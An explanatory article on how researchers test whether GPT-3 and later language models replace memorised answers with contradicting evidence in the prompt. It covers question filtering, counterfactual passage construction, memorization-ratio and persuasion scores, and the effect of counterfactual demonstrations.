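# Updating memorised answers in GPT-3 and later language models with evidence in the prompt

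## What a language model remembers and what a prompt can add

Updating a memorised answer means getting a language model to replace an answer it learned in training with one supported by a passage in its prompt. People who build question-answering systems need to do this whenever the memorised answer is wrong or out of date. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments of this kind on GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI.

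A language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. At each point in this text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, and people use the model by sending it text, called the prompt, and reading the continuation.

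Facts enter the model's weights as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. After training on many sentences in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", the model assigns "Paris" a high probability in that place. It has no separate table of facts that someone could correct. Much of its factual recall seems to happen in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and work rather like a lookup, taking in a pattern and returning information associated with it.

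A language model has limited room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits, a model with 175 billion parameters could hold at most about 350 billion bits, or 44 gigabytes, and one with 6.7 billion parameters less than 2 gigabytes. These capacities are upper limits for ideal training, since the same weights also have to store grammar and reasoning. The year a university was founded takes about nine bits to store if all that is known beforehand is that it falls within the last five centuries.

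Language models learn frequent facts first, and rare ones only if they have capacity left. Li put questions from seven levels of obscurity to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that every tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. This matters when choosing a small, cheap model, which may reason as well as a much larger model from a few years ago but still lack most of the rare facts.

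### Why stored facts go out of date

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain nothing. The cutoff for code-davinci-002, the main model in the 2022 experiments, was June 2021, according to a Chinese translation of OpenAI's documentation hosted by dao-ai. Current models have later cutoffs but still lag behind the present. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists 18 May 2026 for the company's most capable model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026. On its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Anthropic commits to keeping the model in service until at least September 2027, when its newest facts will be more than a year old.

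Training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. When something changed shortly before the cutoff, most of the training text about it may still support the old answer. Outdated information is only one source of error. Si and colleagues point out that models make mistakes even about material in their training data, including Wikipedia.

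### Demonstrations, and a passage that disagrees

A user can show a model what kind of answer to give by putting a few solved examples, or demonstrations, in front of the real question. This is few-shot prompting. Here is an invented prompt with two demonstrations:

```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Answer: the Danube

Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: George Eliot

Question: Who is the monarch of the United Kingdom?
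Answer:
```

The prompt contains no evidence about the British monarchy, so the model has to answer from its weights. That is closed-book answering, and the answer it produces is the memorised answer. A model whose training data end in June 2021 should continue with "Elizabeth II". The second version keeps both demonstrations and changes only the last item:

```
Passage: Elizabeth II died at Balmoral on 8 September 2022.
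Her eldest son succeeded her as Charles III.
Question: Who is the monarch of the United Kingdom?
Answer:
```

Now the prompt supports one answer and the weights another. The model may give either, because it has no rule that ranks passages above training data. It computes a probable continuation, and both the passage and the weights affect the probabilities. The passage in this example is true, but researchers usually use passages they have deliberately falsified, because those are easy to produce in large numbers and the model cannot have learned the new answer in training.

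Demonstrations do not change the weights, and they seem to convey the form of the task more than any facts. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 closed-book, meaning without passages to consult. On quiz questions from TriviaQA, it answered 73.8% correctly with demonstrations from the same collection and 73.0% with demonstrations from a different one, Natural Questions. Adding demonstrations helped somewhat, with the score on Natural Questions rising from 37.0% with 2 to 42.8% with 64. When the prompt includes a passage that disagrees with the model's memory, the demonstrations also have to show whether answers should come from the passage. The two demonstrations in the example above do not show this.

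### The GPT-3 models and their withdrawal

The 2022 study uses "GPT-3" to refer to three models. Its default was code-davinci-002, also known as Codex or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered mainly for writing code. Si and colleagues chose it because it was the most accurate on most of their language tasks in preliminary tests. The other two were text-davinci-001, with 175 billion parameters, and text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion. OpenAI classes both as InstructGPT models, which it trained further to follow instructions, and code-davinci-002 as a base model, without that training.

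Whatever its size, code-davinci-002 was also trained differently from the other two models, so differences between its results and theirs can't be attributed to size alone. Text-davinci-001 and text-curie-001 allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to the same series and differ about 26-fold in parameters, though two models are not much to base a trend on.

OpenAI no longer offers any of the three models. According to its *Deprecations* page, text-davinci-001 and text-curie-001 shut down on 4 January 2024. The page lists code-davinci-002 twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, probably because of what happened in 2023. On 20 March that year, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex three days later. Codex had been free during a long trial period, and people were using it for "all sorts of other purposes" besides code, according to the programmer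 Willison (2023) in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted about a hundred academic papers that relied on it. After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, and its status notice *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) confirms that the model was still running on 2 June. Microsoft, which sold the same models through Azure, gave existing customers until 14 June 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* page.

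Nobody can rerun the 2022 experiments through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was itself scheduled to shut down on 28 September 2026. Si and colleagues released their processed data, scripts and model outputs, so others can check the scoring. Only new experiments can show whether the findings hold for other models.

### The question sets and the two scores

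Five public collections of questions with reference answers come up repeatedly in this field. Si and colleagues used the first four.

- **Natural Questions** consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia.
- **TriviaQA** consists of questions by quiz enthusiasts, with supporting documents that the makers of the set collected afterwards.
- **SQuAD** consists of questions that paid workers wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. Each answer is a stretch of that paragraph.
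- **HotpotQA** consists of questions that take at least two steps, such as asking where the director of a certain film was born.
- **PopQA** consists of questions generated from the database Wikidata, each with a measure of how popular its subject is, so that researchers can compare famous subjects with obscure ones.

The usual score is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after clean-up of capitals, punctuation and, in most versions, articles such as "the". By this measure, code-davinci-002 scored 73.6% on TriviaQA, 40.6% on Natural Questions and 20.2% on SQuAD when given 16 demonstrations and no passages. The SQuAD score reflects more than missing knowledge, because someone looking at a paragraph can easily write a question like "How many people attended the ceremony?", which can't be answered without the paragraph, however much the model has memorised.

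F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Charles III" and the model answers "King Charles III". Two of the answer's three words match, so P = 2/3, and both reference words are present, so R = 1. F1 is then 0.8, while exact match is 0. F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. For "Charles I", P = R = 1/2 and F1 is 0.5, although the answer names a king who died in 1649. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer normally keeps the highest score.

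Exact-match and F1 scores can differ widely. On HotpotQA, plain few-shot prompting of GPT-3 scored 18.0 by exact match and 28.1 by F1. Exact match is useful for tests of updating because it gives no partial credit to an answer that resembles the name it was supposed to replace. However, it also rejects an answer that correctly follows the passage but adds a title or a first name. Anyone who sees an unexpectedly low score should read a sample of the rejected answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

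### Three ways to correct a stored fact

Someone who finds a wrong answer can retrain the model, change selected weights directly, or leave the weights alone and supply evidence in the prompt. Retraining can mean starting from scratch or fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | How long the correction lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
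| Retraining or fine-tuning | A training run, plus texts that contain the new fact | The weights, or a training service run by their owner | For all later prompts, until the next training |
| Editing the weights | A small computation for each fact, plus checks for side effects | The weights | For all later prompts, until the next edit |
| Evidence in the prompt | Extra tokens with every question | Only the ability to send text | For that prompt alone |

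OpenAI used to charge $30 per million tokens of training text to fine-tune the base model davinci, and $3 to fine-tune the smaller curie. A fine-tuned curie then cost $12 per million tokens to use, compared with $2 for the ordinary one. Putting a 200-token passage in a prompt for text-davinci-001, at $20 per million tokens, added 0.4 cents to each question. At the $8 per million input tokens that OpenAI now charges for its most capable model, the same passage adds 0.16 cents. This charge is very small, but it applies to every question for as long as the system runs, and someone or something has to find the right passage each time.

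A correction in the prompt lasts only while it stays there, which can be useful. If the passage turns out to be wrong, deleting it undoes the correction completely, whereas a bad edit or training run stays in the weights and may have affected other answers. When a fact changes every week, replacing a document is also far less work than retraining the model.

Users of GPT-3 had little choice but to update its answers through the prompt. OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own computers and sold access through an interface that accepted and returned text. Methods for editing weights existed by 2022, but Si and colleagues considered them hard to apply to GPT-3 because of its size and because outsiders could not reach its parameters. OpenAI offered fine-tuning for the four base GPT-3 models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci), but not for the three models in their study.

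In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs either. Anyone with the hardware and skill can still use all three methods on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

### The question about larger models

If new information can reach a model only through the prompt, updating an answer depends on whether the model follows the prompt. Si and colleagues were concerned that large models might not, because earlier research had found that larger models memorise more of their training data. A larger model therefore has memorised answers to more questions, and perhaps more firmly, which would make them harder for a contradicting passage to override. Si and colleagues asked whether models as large as GPT-3 can "forget" such knowledge when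 necessary and update it. A prompt doesn't erase anything, and the old answer should return once the passage is removed, so they tested only whether the model sets its memorised answer aside while the passage is there.

It was reasonable to expect larger models to be either more or less likely to replace a memorised answer with one from the prompt. Larger models memorise more facts, but they also tend to read better, which should make them more likely to find the answer in the passage and to recognise from the demonstrations that answers should come from there. To measure which effect is stronger, an experimenter first has to establish what the model has memorised for each question.

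## Building a test: finding memorised answers and writing passages that contradict them

### Step 1: ask without a passage

Researchers usually find out what a model has memorised by asking it every question without a passage and keeping the questions it answers correctly. Si and colleagues did this with about 36,000 questions from the training part of Natural Questions and 18,000 from SQuAD, using 16 demonstrations. They kept only the 21,188 and 7,035 questions that GPT-3 answered correctly (59% and 39%). Without this closed-book filter, a model that had never learned a fact would read the new answer off the passage, and the experimenter would mistake that for an update.

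A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the rest. If half of its 60 guesses are right, 70 questions pass the filter, and 30 of those (43%) were guessed. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer is a name or a year, but they are still possible.

Including answers that a model only guessed in a test makes the model look easier to update than it is. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, asked each question five times without a passage and then supplied one that contradicted the most frequent answer. When no answer had come up more than once, the model repeated its earlier answer only 3% of the time, and this share rose as the five answers became more consistent. They therefore keep a question only if the same answer comes up at least three times in five, which left 85% of their TriviaQA questions,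 60% of Natural Questions and 30% of NewsQA, a set about news articles. The five answers need to be sampled randomly, because a model that always picks the most probable token will usually give the same answer each time. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) instead counts a fact as known if the share of correct samples is above a fixed threshold, and as unknown only if every sample is wrong.

Asking a question repeatedly in the same words doesn't show whether the answer depends on those words. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that an uncommon wording can make a model fail on a fact it has memorised. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore tries 30 paraphrases of each question, with several instructions and five settings for choosing tokens, and treats a fact as accessible if any combination produces the right answer. *Same Question, Different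 Answers* (2026) notes about a similar measure that one success shows that the model has memorised the fact, but not that it uses it reliably.

A threshold of one success in 30 is too lenient for a test of updating, because it includes weakly memorised answers that almost any passage would displace. It is useful for choosing questions the model does not know, since the model should fail those in every wording.

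In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used a much stricter filter. They took questions with two competing answers, showed the model each answer and asked, in several wordings, whether it was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted the same answer every time and rejected the other. The rejection matters because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. Of roughly 13,670 questions, 6,217 remained for Qwen2.5-7B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and 177 for OLMo2-7B.

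A filter this strict makes results less precise because it leaves fewer questions. If a model keeps its old answer 4.5% of the time, a test with 177 questions measures that rate to within about three percentage points either way, and one with 21,188 questions to within 0.3. The remaining questions also differ between models, so it is safer to compare two models only on questions that the filter keeps for both.

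A further check removes questions that the model can't answer even from the original passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, kept only the questions the model answered correctly when given that passage. The closed-book filter is still needed, because the model may have taken the answer from the passage rather than from memory. Using both filters separates failures to update from failures to read. Reading failures can be common. When Sun and colleagues gave Mistral-7B passages that agreed with its memorised answer and told it to use only the passage, it chose the right option only 65.3% of the time.

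### Step 2: swap the name in a real passage

The easiest way to make a contradicting passage is to take a real one and replace the answer. Longpre and colleagues automated this with a program that keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The program then picks a replacement and puts it wherever the old answer occurs in the passage. The model should now give the replacement as its answer.

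One of the questions asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and its passage describes gates guarded by Saint Peter. The table shows how each of the four rules can change that passage and the ratings each kind of substitution received.

| Substitution | Rule for the replacement | "Saint Peter" becomes | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Same type, from the answers in the same question set | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
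| Type-swap | Different type, from the same question set | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| Popularity | Same type, from Wikidata, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| None | Original passage | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

Corpus substitution is the standard choice, and Si and colleagues used it for GPT-3. Type-swap passages are deliberately absurd, to test how a model handles an answer that cannot be right. Popularity substitution tests whether the fame of the new name matters. Alias substitution creates no conflict, so it is a useful control. If the model's answers get worse after an alias swap, the editing itself causes some of the errors.

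Longpre and colleagues rated 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. For fluency, they judged whether the new name fitted the passage grammatically. For correctness, they read the question and the edited passage, marked the words that answered the question and compared them with the intended answer. After corpus substitution, their answers matched the intended ones 82% of the time, so a model that read as well as they did would also score about 82%, give or take eight points because the sample was small. GPT-3's best update rate on Natural Questions, 85.4%, may therefore be close to the highest score possible on this kind of test.

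Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, and the rest often points to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Washington D.C." is replaced with "London", producing the evidence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The edited sentence supports "London", but it still contains the name Washington and a description that fits only that city. When a model keeps its old answer here, the test can't show whether it ignored the passage or read all of it and treated the new name as a mistake.

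Some traces of the old answer contain no part of the name. In an example from *DisentQA* (2022), John Locke replaces Michelangelo, but the passage still says that he sculpted the Pietà. Pronouns, ages and nationalities can also reveal the old answer. *MemoReason* (2026) records such details for each entity and replaces them along with the name, using 14 entity types instead of five. With a simpler program, it helps to search every edited passage for aliases and single words of the old answer, and to read a sample for clues the search would miss.

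### Generate a whole passage instead

Xie and colleagues avoid leftover text by having a language model write the false passage from scratch. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model under test for an answer and a paragraph of background, without evidence. Discard refusals and malformed replies, but keep wrong answers, since the model has stored those too.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it. If the memorised answer was wrong, the new answer is the true one.
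3. Run an entailment check, in which a separate model judges whether one text follows from another. The background has to support the memorised answer, and the new passage has to support the new one.
4. Run a consistency check. Give the model its own background paragraph as evidence, ask the question again, and drop the question if the answer changes.

The entailment checker was right on 99% of 200 hand-checked examples. The consistency check removes weak memories, since a model should keep giving a firm answer after it is shown its own argument for that answer. On PopQA, this check removed from 2.3% (Llama2-70B) to 16.6% (Vicuna-33B) of the remaining questions.

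These checks kept 56% of the questions in PopQA for ChatGPT and only 27% for Vicuna-33B. ChatGPT gave a usable answer to 12,435 of the 14,267 questions, and the model's own background supported its answer in 9,359 of those. The consistency check left 8,920, of which 7,949 had a false passage that passed the entailment check.

Generated passages also have problems. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the official French government website and a royal palace as support. A substituted passage would only have mentioned the name. So if a model follows generated passages more often, it may be because they are coherent, but it may also be because they are longer, repeat the claim or cite invented sources. Some items are also flawed. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer against a generated passage, and attributed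 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a common-sense question that made the false claim unacceptable, or a question that suggested its own answer.

Other methods give the experimenter more control over the false claim. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) changes a Wikidata fact by substituting a similar entity of the same type, then has a model write a passage around the altered fact. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses fixed templates. A passage about a building gives the architect, the year and the country in three short sentences, and the experimenter changes one of these facts. Templates keep length and style constant, but few real documents look like these passages.

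A test can also vary the plausibility of the contradiction separately. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. The contradicting passage can attribute them to something plausible, such as the gravity of Mars, or something implausible, such as a dance party. Testing both kinds shows how much of a model's resistance comes from the absurdity of the claim rather than from its memory.

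### Use real documents and real changes

Most people who want to update a model's answers have true passages and a model that is wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) builds a test for that situation by reversing the closed-book filter and keeping the questions the model answers wrongly. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the real passage says cholera. An entailment check then removed answers that did not conflict with the passage, such as ones that were just too broad. For Llama2-7B, this left 6,916 of 12,836 questions from Natural Questions.

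Unedited passages contain no traces of editing. But a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to be a guess, and the procedure doesn't check whether the model's memories are stable. If the model retains few of its answers, that could partly be because those memories were weak to begin with. Huang and colleagues combine real passages with their three-in-five rule for stable answers, and they require two language models to agree that the answer and the passage conflict. Human annotators agreed with those labels 90.4% of the time. Of 7,314 Natural Questions items, 4,419 had a stable answer and 1,409 of those conflicted with the passage, so this more realistic test is also much smaller.

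Facts that have changed are another source of conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the DynamicQA collection, which separates static facts from those that change over time and those that people dispute. A good test for a production system would include a few hundred facts that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model is likely to have memorised the old answers firmly, because they were correct throughout training, and the new passages are true. The collection needs updating for each model with a later cutoff.

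A sensible test would use corpus substitution to produce most of the passages and generated passages to check that the result doesn't depend on leftover traces of the original answer. It would also include a smaller set of facts that have actually changed, to see whether results from either method predict performance in use.

### Step 3: sort the answers and compute the ratio

Each test question now has a memorised answer and a different answer in the passage. The model has retained its answer if it gives the first and updated if it gives the second. Anything else counts as other. Longpre and colleagues summarise the first two outcomes in the memorization ratio:

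M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. With the best prompt on Natural Questions, GPT-3 gave the original answer on 4.5% of questions and the substitute on 85.4%, so M = 4.5 / (4.5 + 85.4), or 5.0%.

The ratio leaves out the other answers, which is harmless when there are few of them. In the test by Si and colleagues, the small model text-curie-001 retained the memorised answer on 14.8% of questions, updated to the passage's answer on 40.0% and gave some other answer on 45.2%. Its ratio is about 27%, so the passage's answer makes up 73% of the answers the ratio counts but only 40% of all answers. For someone who needs the new answer to appear, the update share is the first figure to check, and the ratio is useful only for seeing why updates fail.

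Publishing all three shares also lets readers check the arithmetic. For T5, an older model used as the baseline, Si and colleagues list 20% retained, 33% updated and 47% other, with a ratio of 30%, but those shares give 20 / (20 + 33), or 38%. The T5 results are only loosely comparable with GPT-3's because they come from Longpre and colleagues, who selected questions that the model could answer with the original passage rather than closed-book.

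### Errors in matching the answers

Some answers end up in the "other" group because the scorer fails to match them to either the original answer or the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers from their corpus-substitution test. Three were versions of the original answer, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, and should have counted as retained. Five were versions of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and should have counted as updated. Another five were different answers that the passage also supported. The rest, about two-thirds, were plain errors, mostly answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. Adding Wikidata's aliases to both reference answers catches some of the mismatches, but not shortened names that Wikidata doesn't list.

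Exact match is a poor measure when a model answers in full sentences. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary prompt with several passages and measured an exact match of 2.5% on Natural Questions, although 45.6% of the responses agreed with the passage by a looser measure. After fine-tuning on question–answer pairs, the two figures were 58.0% and 58.4%, which suggests that format accounted for most of the gap. Demonstrations with short answers also help because they lead the model to answer in that format.

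Accepting any response that contains the right name causes the opposite error, because a response such as "London, not Washington D.C." contains both answers. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by offering three options: the memorised answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". This makes scoring easy, but it puts the memorised answer into the prompt and removes most of the ways a model could go wrong on its own. Kortukov and colleagues let the model answer freely and use a separate model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same. A general language model can also do this, but Sun and colleagues found that such judges made mistakes when the test's correct answer contradicted what the judges had memorised, and switched to multiple choice for most of their tasks.

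A passage from a real document may contain the memorised answer as well as the new one. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, the question is who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's memorised answer is Beyoncé. If the model answers Beyoncé again, it may have relied on memory or picked the wrong name from the passage. For Llama2-7B, 5% to 28% of the passages contained the memorised answer, depending on the question set. Questions with such passages are worth scoring separately.

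Including facts the model never memorised distorts the result without causing a visible error. If a model retains its answer for 20% of the facts it has memorised, updates it for 60% and gives another answer for 20%, M is 25%. If a fifth of the test instead consists of lucky guesses, on which the model never retains the old answer and updates 80% of the time, the combined shares are 16% retained and 64% updated, and M falls to 20%. One way to check for this is to group the questions by how consistently the model answered them without a passage. If the retained share rises steeply with consistency, the filter has let in too many guesses.

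### Scores based on probabilities

A passage can also change how likely a model is to give each answer without changing which answer comes first. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure this with two scores. The persuasion score belongs to one passage c and one question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer when the model sees the passage, and p(a | q) is its average probability across all the passages in the test. The score is zero if the probabilities with the passage equal these averages, and it grows as they move away from them. The score is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

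The susceptibility score belongs to the question alone. It is the average persuasion score over all passages, weighted by how often each one occurs:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty (entropy) about the answer, on average, so it lies between zero and the entropy of the averaged answer probabilities.

In an example with invented numbers, the question about the British monarch has only two possible answers. With each of three irrelevant passages, the model gives "Elizabeth II" a probability of 90% and "Charles III" 10%. With a fourth passage, about the succession, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. If all four passages are equally common, the average probabilities are 72.5% and 27.5%. The succession passage has a persuasion score of 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.725) + 0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 0.60 nats, and each irrelevant passage scores about 0.09.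 The question's susceptibility is the mean of the four scores, about 0.22 nats, out of a maximum of 0.59 with these averages.

These scores can rank individual passages and questions, whereas the memorization ratio usually describes a whole test. They also work when a passage agrees with the model's memory. But they measure the size of a change, not its direction, so a passage that pushes the model towards a third answer can score as high as one that produces the right update. In Pythia-6.9b, Du and colleagues found that questions about entities with a high memorization ratio had low susceptibility. When the ratio was low, susceptibility could be high or low, depending on how confident the model had been without a passage.

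Du and colleagues estimated the scores from 600 constructed passages for each of 122 kinds of fact, and a different selection of passages could give different scores. They also looked only at the probabilities of the next token, because sampling many complete answers would have taken too much computation. This version therefore can't distinguish answers that start with the same token, such as Charles II and Charles III. The method also needs access to token probabilities, while sorting answers into retained, updated and other needs only the text.

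## Writing a prompt that makes the model update its answer

Whether GPT-3 replaced a memorised answer depended mostly on the demonstrations in its prompt. Si and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 altered passages and questions, using four prompts that differed only in their 16 opening demonstrations. The model updated about 25% of its answers with the least effective demonstrations and about 85% with the most effective.

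### Four kinds of demonstration

Every prompt ended with an altered passage and a question about it, and the model had to supply the answer. Si and colleagues write P for a passage, Q for a question and A for its original answer. A prime marks a substitution, so P' is an altered passage and A' the name that now answers the question. Here is an invented demonstration of each kind:

```
(Q, A)
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
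Answer: George Eliot

(P, Q, A)
Passage: Middlemarch is a novel by George Eliot, set in the Midlands.
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: George Eliot

(Q, A')
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: Anthony Trollope

(P', Q, A')
Passage: Middlemarch is a novel by Anthony Trollope, set in the Midlands.
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: Anthony Trollope
```

Only the (P', Q, A') examples, called counterfactual demonstrations, show the model exactly what the test requires, which is to answer from a passage that contradicts its memory.

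| Question set | Demonstrations | Retained | Updated | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | (Q, A) | 60.8% | 25.8% | 13.4% | 70.2% |
| Natural Questions | (P, Q, A) | 59.1% | 25.4% | 15.5% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | (Q, A') | 10.4% | 56.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Natural Questions | (P', Q, A') | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| SQuAD | (Q, A) | 58.0% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
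| SQuAD | (P, Q, A) | 32.8% | 52.9% | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| SQuAD | (Q, A') | 15.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% | 24.3% |
| SQuAD | (P', Q, A') | 7.1% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 7.8% |

Replacing plain question–answer pairs with counterfactual demonstrations made the model update about 12,600 more of its answers to the 21,188 questions from Natural Questions. The model and the method of making the test passages were the same, so the difference can't be due to firmer memories or worse passages. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, though, because each prompt used 16 randomly drawn examples and Si and colleagues report only one result per prompt.

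### Why ordinary passages taught GPT-3 so little

Adding 16 examples of answering from a passage had almost no effect on Natural Questions. The model kept 59.1% of its memorised answers with the examples and 60.8% without them. The reason is probably that memory and passage agree in an ordinary example. A model can produce "George Eliot" by copying the name from the passage or by recalling it, so the example doesn't favour either method. The two methods first give different answers at the test question.

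An ordinary demonstration can still be informative if the model doesn't know the answer, because the model then needs the passage to find it. GPT-3 could answer 59% of the sampled Natural Questions items without a passage, so it would know the answers to nine or ten of 16 random demonstrations and need the passage for the other six or seven. It knew only 39% of the SQuAD items, so it would need the passage for about ten. This may partly explain why ordinary passages did help on SQuAD, where they cut retention from 58.0% to 32.8%. The wording of the SQuAD questions may also have helped. Their writers had the paragraph in front of them and tended to follow its wording closely, which makes the answer easier to locate. Si and colleagues did not test either explanation.

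Examples that give false answers without passages, (Q, A'), show that the usual answer is wrong but not where to find the right one. With these examples, GPT-3 retained only 10.4% of its answers on Natural Questions, but about a third of its responses were neither the memorised answer nor the passage's. Among the answers that were not retained, 66% came from the altered passage with plain pairs (25.8 out of 39.2), 63% with false answers alone, and 89% with counterfactual demonstrations. So the false answers made the model less likely to repeat its memorised answer, but no better at finding the substitute.

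A high retained share suggests that the prompt doesn't direct the model to prefer the passage. If the retained share is low but many answers fall under "other", the model has stopped relying on memory but isn't finding or copying the new answer.

### The two other GPT-3 models

Text-davinci-001 retained 7.2% of its answers on Natural Questions, updated 57.9% and gave another answer to 34.9%, for a memorization ratio of 11.0%. The much smaller text-curie-001 retained 14.8% and updated 40.0%, for a ratio of 26.9%. In this pair, the larger model was easier to update, contrary to the worry that memorising more facts would make it harder.

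The comparison may understate the difference. Si and colleagues describe only one set of 21,188 questions, chosen because GPT-3 answered them correctly without a passage. If text-curie-001 was tested on the same set, it had probably never learned many of the answers and so couldn't retain them. Its 14.8% retention rate would then be lower than if it had been tested only on facts it knew.

Neither model came close to code-davinci-002's 85.4%, although text-davinci-001 retained only slightly more of its answers than code-davinci-002 did. Most of the shortfall comes from answers in the "other" column. Because code-davinci-002 differs from the other two models in more than instruction training, the results don't show how that training affects updating.

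### Correcting the comparison with T5

Si and colleagues also compare GPT-3 with the 770-million-parameter T5 model that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. Si and colleagues print a memorization ratio of 30% for T5, but the shares printed beside it give 20 / (20 + 33), or 38%. Swapping the 33% updated and 47% other would give 20 / (20 + 47), or 30%.

Figures in the original study suggest that the "update" and "other" columns are transposed. Longpre and colleagues write that their model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time on Natural Questions, and they report a memorization ratio of 29.5% for the questions in its training set. Together, these figures imply that the model updated about 48% of its answers, so the correct figure for T5 is probably 47% rather than 33%. This correction reduces GPT-3's lead from 52 percentage points to 38, which is still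 large.

The questions were also chosen differently for the two models, which on balance probably favours T5. Its filter removed items that T5 couldn't read correctly, which raises its update share. The closed-book filter for GPT-3 kept any passages that were hard to read, and GPT-3 had a memorised answer to overcome on nearly every item.

However, T5 had been fine-tuned on these questions, so it had an unusually good chance to memorise the answers. On development questions whose answers did not appear in the training set, T5's ratio was only 1.5%. Comparing GPT-3 with T5 on unfamiliar questions would therefore have led to a quite different conclusion about which model relies more on memory.

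Longpre and colleagues also found that larger T5 models gave memorised answers more often. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The two GPT-3 models showed the opposite trend, and the training examples may explain the difference. T5 was trained on passages chosen by a retriever, some of which did not contain the answer, so recalling the answer was often the better strategy. The ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained on less relevant passages and fell when the passages always contained the answer. GPT-3's counterfactual demonstrations always favoured reading the answer from the passage. A larger model may have more to recall, but the examples it learns from seem to matter at least as much.

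### Asking what the passage says

A prompt can also reduce the conflict by asking a different question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compare several ways of doing this. An attributed prompt adds a phrase such as "based on the given text" to the question. An instruction prompt puts a general direction to read the passage in front of it. An opinion-based prompt goes further, presenting the passage as something a narrator said and asking for the narrator's view. Applied to the question about the British monarch, it might look like this:

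```
A reporter said: "Elizabeth II died at Balmoral on 8 September 2022.
Her eldest son succeeded her as Charles III."
Question: Who is the monarch of the United Kingdom, in the reporter's
opinion?
Answer:
```

The model has not memorised what this reporter thinks, so it has to take the answer from the quotation. However, "Elizabeth II" is still a likely continuation after a question about the British monarch, so the rewording makes the old answer less suitable but can't rule it out.

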